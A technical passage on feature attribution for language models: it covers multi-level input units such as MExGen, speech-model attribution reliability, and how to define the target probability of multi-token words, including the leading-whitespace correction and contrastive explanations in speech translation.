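Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, designed MExGen for long inputs, such as articles for a model to summarise. They think tokens may be too fine a unit. MExGen first scores paragraphs or sentences, then divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. Users can exclude punctuation, prompt templates and system prompts.

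Suppose an article has 20 sentences of 25 words each. Removing each word in turn takes 500 runs of the model, while removing each sentence in turn takes 20. If MExGen then splits the three highest-scoring sentences into words and scores those 75 words along with the other 17 sentences, it needs another 92 runs, for a total of 112.

In a deletion test that removed up to 20 per cent of the tokens, all three versions of MExGen beat SHAP's method for grouping tokens into spans in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On questions answered by Llama 3 8B, the best version scored 57.0 and the SHAP method scored 38.5, where higher is better. The units probably explain only part of this lead. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave Captum's version of LIME the same units as MExGen, MExGen's own version still did better, so how a method samples altered texts also matters.

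Starting with large units can also miss important words. If one word in a sentence adds 0.5 to the output and another subtracts 0.5, the sentence may score close to zero, and MExGen won't divide it. MExGen also selects sentences by their highest scores, not their highest absolute scores, so it can leave a sentence with a large negative score undivided.

### Evidence from speech

The clearest comparison between removing words and merging the scores of smaller units comes from speech. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) studied wav2vec2, a model that takes recorded sound as input, in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. One second of sound contains 16,000 numbers, so an attribution method can start with units far smaller than a word.

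Shen and colleagues trained the model nine times for each task, with different random seeds. The tasks were to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender, or the intent of a spoken command, such as the action it asked for. Accuracy was at least 99 per cent on every task. They then measured how far the explanations from each of the 36 pairs of runs agreed on the top 20 per cent of the input.

For the intent tasks, they first computed fine-grained scores and averaged them over each word, but agreement did not exceed 0.6 with any method. Agreement was much higher when they instead removed the stretch of sound that matched each word. They suggest that changing a tiny stretch of sound has a small, noisy effect, and that averaging the scores afterwards does not fix this.

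Word units didn't help consistently when the model had to identify the speaker or their gender. The relevant clues, such as pitch, are probably spread over the whole recording, so different training runs can rely on different parts of it. Removing words is therefore more reliable when the model's decision depends on particular words.

High agreement between training runs does not prove faithfulness, because a method can be wrong in the same way every time. The advantage may also be smaller for text, where a word usually has a few pieces instead of thousands of numbers. To run a similar test on text, researchers would train a classifier several times and compare summed piece scores with whole-word scores.

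### Keeping the detail inside a word

A single score for a whole word doesn't show which part of it mattered. If a model relies on the "un" in "unintended", removing the whole word can't separate the effect of the prefix from that of the rest. It also can't show whether two pieces had opposite effects. This limitation matters most when studying the tokenizer itself, or words with several meaningful parts, as in Turkish.

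The Owen value scores individual pieces while keeping them grouped into words. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a Shapley value that counts only the orders in which the members of a group follow one another. If the output requires "not" and all three pieces of another word, 12 of the 24 possible orders keep the pieces together. "Not" comes last in six of these and each piece comes last in two, so "not" gets 1/2 and each piece gets 1/6. The pieces' scores add up to 1/2, which is what the word would get as one unit. If the output required only "not" and the first piece, that piece would get 1/2 and the other two pieces would get zero.

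The method still has to remove single pieces to divide a word's score among them. But it adds all the pieces of one word before starting on the next, so each altered text contains at most one broken word.

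## Explaining a predicted word made of several pieces

Generative models also write words in pieces, such as "matron" as the two tokens mat and ron. To explain why a model wrote that word, a researcher first has to choose a target, the number that the attribution scores explain. The target can be the output for the first piece, the product of the pieces' probabilities, or a corrected probability for the whole word. Changing the target can change an input word's score and even reverse its sign.

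### The first piece as the target

In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used the first piece as the target when the next word had several. They gave GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2 ten words of a story at a time, scored how much each word contributed to predicting the next one, and used the scores to predict the brain activity of 147 people who had listened to the stories in a scanner. For most methods they explained the first piece's logit, and for the perturbation method they explained its probability. In Llama 2 and Phi-2, the first piece sometimes decoded to an empty string because of the space before the word, so in those cases they used the second piece.

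The convention of explaining only the first piece needs just one target per word, and it loses little if that piece determines the rest. Some evidence suggests that the first token is the hardest part of an answer to predict. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) traced factual answers such as "New York City" through the layers of language models. The second and third tokens became likely predictions in much earlier layers than the first. However, these answers often contain several words, so the result may not hold for the pieces of a single word.

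The first piece is a poor target when many words share it. Suppose a tokenizer splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron". After "I was a", an explanation of the first piece of "matron" would be identical to an explanation of "mat", and an input word that affected only the choice of "ron" would score zero. Answers to questions have the same problem if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, because 4 and 49 then start with the same token.

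Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, ran into this problem when they used first-token probabilities to track a model's confidence in its answer as it reasoned. Different answers shared a first token with the final answer in 9 per cent of cases on average, and the rate varied considerably between tasks. The researchers discarded any reasoning trace where this happened. Rahimi and colleagues could not easily do the same, because they needed scores for a continuous story. The effect on their averages may be small, though, because common words are usually single tokens.

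### Why "mat" can seem more likely than "matron"

Multiplying the probabilities of all the pieces takes the whole word into account. If a word $w$ has the pieces $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and follows the context $c$, the product and its logarithm are

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} p(s_j \mid c, s_{<j}), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(s_j \mid c, s_{<j})$$

Here $s_{<j}$ stands for the pieces before $s_j$. Captum uses the sum of log-probabilities as its default target for language models, and Admoni and colleagues used the same sum for whole answers.

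But the product of the pieces' probabilities is the probability that the text continues with those pieces, whether or not the word ends there. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, trace the problem to tokenizers that attach a space to the start of a word. The token for "mat" includes the space before the word but not the one after it, so its probability also covers cases where the model goes on to write "matron".

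Suppose that after "At the school, I was a", a model gives the piece mat a probability of 0.010, and then gives ron a probability of 0.90. The product for "matron" is 0.009, so the word "mat" seems more likely than "matron", even though ron is very likely to follow mat. The product can never exceed the probability of mat.

The probabilities of all possible words can also add up to more than one. Oh and Schuler prove this with an extreme case. If a model is certain to write one piece and then certain to continue it with another, the word made of the first piece alone and the longer word made of both pieces each get a probability of 1, for a total of 2.

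### Correcting the probability of a word

Oh and Schuler's correction moves the space from the front of the word to the end. It has three steps:

1. Multiply the probabilities of the word's pieces.
2. Divide by the probability that a space comes before the word, which is the total probability of all tokens that start a new word after the context.
3. Multiply by the probability that a space follows the word, which is the same total calculated after the word's last piece.

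If $B(\cdot)$ is the total probability of the tokens that start a new word, the result is

$$p(w \mid c) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(s_j \mid c, s_{<j}) \times \frac{B(c, w)}{B(c)}$$

In the example, let the probability of a new word be 0.98 after "I was a", 0.08 after "mat" and 0.95 after "matron". The corrected probabilities are

$$p(\text{mat}) = 0.010 \times \frac{0.08}{0.98} \approx 0.0008, \qquad p(\text{matron}) = 0.009 \times \frac{0.95}{0.98} \approx 0.0087$$

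"Matron" is now more than ten times as likely as "mat". The correction adds little computation because it uses only probabilities that the model already computes.

Pimentel and Meister (2024) independently derived the same correction in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. Their formula also counts the end of the text as a way for a word to end. They show that the plain product is already correct if a tokenizer marks the ends of words instead of the beginnings, except in special cases such as the last word of a text. With tokenizers that mark beginnings, the first word of a text often has no space before it and needs a separate correction.

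The correction also depends on what counts as a word. If only a space can end a word, "matron" followed by a comma is part of the longer unit "matron,". If punctuation also ends a word, $B$ must include the tokens for commas and full stops. Pimentel and Meister leave this choice to the researcher, who should state it in any explanation because a comma is often the most likely next token.

Oh and Schuler studied sentences in which readers first take "the room" as the object of "left" and then reach the verb "turned". GPT-2 gave a comma a high probability after "room", so a space was unlikely. The usual calculation includes this unlikely space in the probability of "turned", while the corrected one includes it in the probability of "room". An attribution map for "turned" based on the usual calculation would therefore partly explain why there was no comma.

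The correction nearly disappears over a whole sentence because the space after each word is also the space before the next, so the terms cancel except at the two ends. The correction therefore matters much more for explaining one word than for explaining a long answer.

### How the target changes the scores

Suppose that removing "school" from the context lowers the probability of mat from 0.010 to 0.008 and the probability of ron after mat from 0.90 to 0.30. The probability that "mat" ends there rises from 0.08 to 0.60, and the other probabilities stay the same. If the score for "school" is the fall in the target's natural logarithm, the results are:

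| Word to explain | First piece | Product of pieces | Corrected word probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "matron" | 0.22 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| "mat" | 0.22 | 0.22 | −1.79 |

Using only the first piece as the target misses most of the effect of "school" on "matron". For "mat", both uncorrected targets give "school" a positive score, although "school" makes the complete word "mat" less likely.

For gradient methods, the logarithm turns the corrected probability into a sum, so its gradient with respect to an input embedding $e_i$ is also a sum:

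$$\frac{\partial \log p(w \mid c)}{\partial e_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \log p(s_j \mid c, s_{<j})}{\partial e_i} + \frac{\partial \log B(c,w)}{\partial e_i} - \frac{\partial \log B(c)}{\partial e_i}$$

Scores from gradient times input add up in the same way, and so do scores from integrated gradients if every term uses the same baseline and path. Gradient norms do not add up, because opposite gradients can cancel, as they can when software merges input pieces. To explain the whole word, software should therefore add the gradients of all the terms before taking the norm.

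The formula for softmax also shows when the correction will matter. For either correction term,

$$\frac{\partial \log B}{\partial e_i} = (1-B)\,(g_{\text{start}} - g_{\text{cont}})$$

where $g_{\text{start}}$ is the average gradient of the logits for tokens that start a new word, weighted by their probabilities, and $g_{\text{cont}}$ is the same average for tokens that continue the current word. The factor $1-B$ is 0.05 after "matron" but 0.92 after "mat". Correcting the target should therefore change few gradient explanations, mainly those of words that the model expects to continue.

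The gradient of a piece's log-probability also contains the factor $1-p$, which is 0.99 for "mat" and only 0.10 for "ron". A gradient map of "matron" may therefore mostly reflect the first piece, even though removing "school" affected the second piece far more.

Even for a single token, explaining its logit, probability or log-probability can rank the prompt tokens differently. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions. The correlation between prompt-token rankings was 0.57 for logits and log-probabilities, and 0.47 for log-probabilities and probabilities. At a single input, the gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability, so both give the same ranking. But integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points, and the probability changes from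 point to point, so the two totals can rank the tokens differently.

Merging the scores of output pieces afterwards can also change the target of the explanation. Sarti and colleagues give example code for Inseq that merges pieces on both the input and the output side. In the example, "school" scores 0.22 for "mat" and 1.10 for "ron". These sum to 1.32, the score for the product, but Inseq's default rule for pieces keeps only the 1.10.

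### Credit for the word's own earlier pieces

When a model writes "matron" as two tokens, mat and ron, it has already written mat by the time it predicts ron. Without mat, ron would be a very unlikely next token, so mat may get a higher score than anything in the prompt. This correctly explains why the model continued mat with ron, but not why it chose "matron", because mat is part of that choice.

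Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the general mistake of reading a high score on the model's own earlier output as evidence that the prompt did not matter. In Nguyen's experiment, the earlier output received 29 per cent of the total absolute attribution, the question 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to chat-format tokens, much of it to BOS. The answers were up to 16 tokens long, so these figures do not isolate the share that went to earlier pieces of the same word.

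The text a model has already written also tends to contribute a larger share to each prediction as the output grows. Voita and colleagues found that, with each step of their translation model, the source sentence contributed less and the translation so far contributed more. If the same happens within words, the prompt will contribute a smaller share to the later pieces of a long word than to the first.

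To see how the prompt led to a word, a researcher can keep the word's earlier pieces fixed and score only the prompt. Nguyen did this for whole answers by using the same embeddings for the earlier output in the baseline and the real input, so the earlier output scored exactly zero. This also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.63.

Captum's gradient code drops the scores of earlier target tokens, then adds up the prompt's scores over all the target tokens. The dropped scores should be zero with integrated gradients, because the code attaches the same earlier tokens to the input and the baseline, but they can be nonzero with gradient times input. With either method, Captum leaves out the correction for the end of the word.

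### A test on speech translation

*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to use corrected word probabilities in feature attribution. It studied models that translate spoken English into French, Italian or Spanish, where a speaker's "I am curious" requires a masculine or feminine adjective. Its contrastive explanations show which parts of the audio made the model produce, for example, the Italian "curiosa" (feminine) rather than "curioso" (masculine).

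Contrastive explanations make the choice of target harder, because the two words being compared can have different numbers of pieces. According to Conti and colleagues, *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) avoided the problem by comparing only single tokens. The first-piece convention can fail completely. The model's tokenizer splits "studentessa" (a female student) into "studente", which is the masculine form, and "ssa". Both words have the same first piece, so the contrast between them would be zero for every part of the sound.

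In one sentence, the model wrote "studentessa", but the uncorrected product of the piece probabilities was higher for "studente" (0.908) than for "studentessa" (0.899). After correction, the probability of "studente" fell to 0.004, because the model gave a high probability to "ssa" as the next piece.

To explain a choice between two words, the method silences random parts of the sound and measures how far the chosen word's share of their combined probability falls. The share of "studentessa" starts at 0.50 without the correction and at about 0.996 with it, assuming that the correction barely changes the probability of "studentessa" itself.

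Conti and colleagues used a deletion test to compare the explanations. They removed the highest-scoring parts of the sound and measured how often the model still produced one of the two words (coverage) and how often it then switched to the other gender (the flip rate). Flip rates did not differ significantly between the plain product and the corrected probability in any of the three languages (p-values from 0.61 to 0.998). Coverage differed significantly in Spanish and Italian, but the differences were small.

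The test therefore does not show that corrected probabilities improve explanations. It could hardly have detected an improvement limited to words like "studente", because the two methods ranked the chosen word and the alternative differently in fewer than ten cases. The main experiment covered 975 terms for English to French alone. The p-values are also hard to interpret, because the statistical tests treated successive deletion steps as separate observations, even though each step removes more sound from the same recordings.

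Even for "studentessa", the correction might not change which parts of the sound rank highest. Let $q$ be the probability that ssa follows studente, and suppose that the word otherwise ends after studente. The probability of studente cancels out of the share, which is $q/(1+q)$ without the correction and about $q$ with it. Both increase with $q$, so silencing a part of the sound that lowers one also lowers the other, though the corrected scores would be larger.

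The paper's stronger result comes from changing the formula for the contrast. The older formula subtracts the fall in the alternative's probability from the fall in the chosen word's. For French, its maps had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive maps, compared with 0.33 for the newer formula, which is based on shares. With the newer formula, removing the top 5 per cent of the sound made the model switch more than 70 per cent of the feminine words it still covered to the masculine. Both formulas used corrected probabilities, so the correction does not explain this improvement.

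A more direct test would use only pairs where one word begins with the other, such as "professore" and "professoressa". Researchers could then compare flip rates with and without the correction on the cases where it changes the probabilities most.
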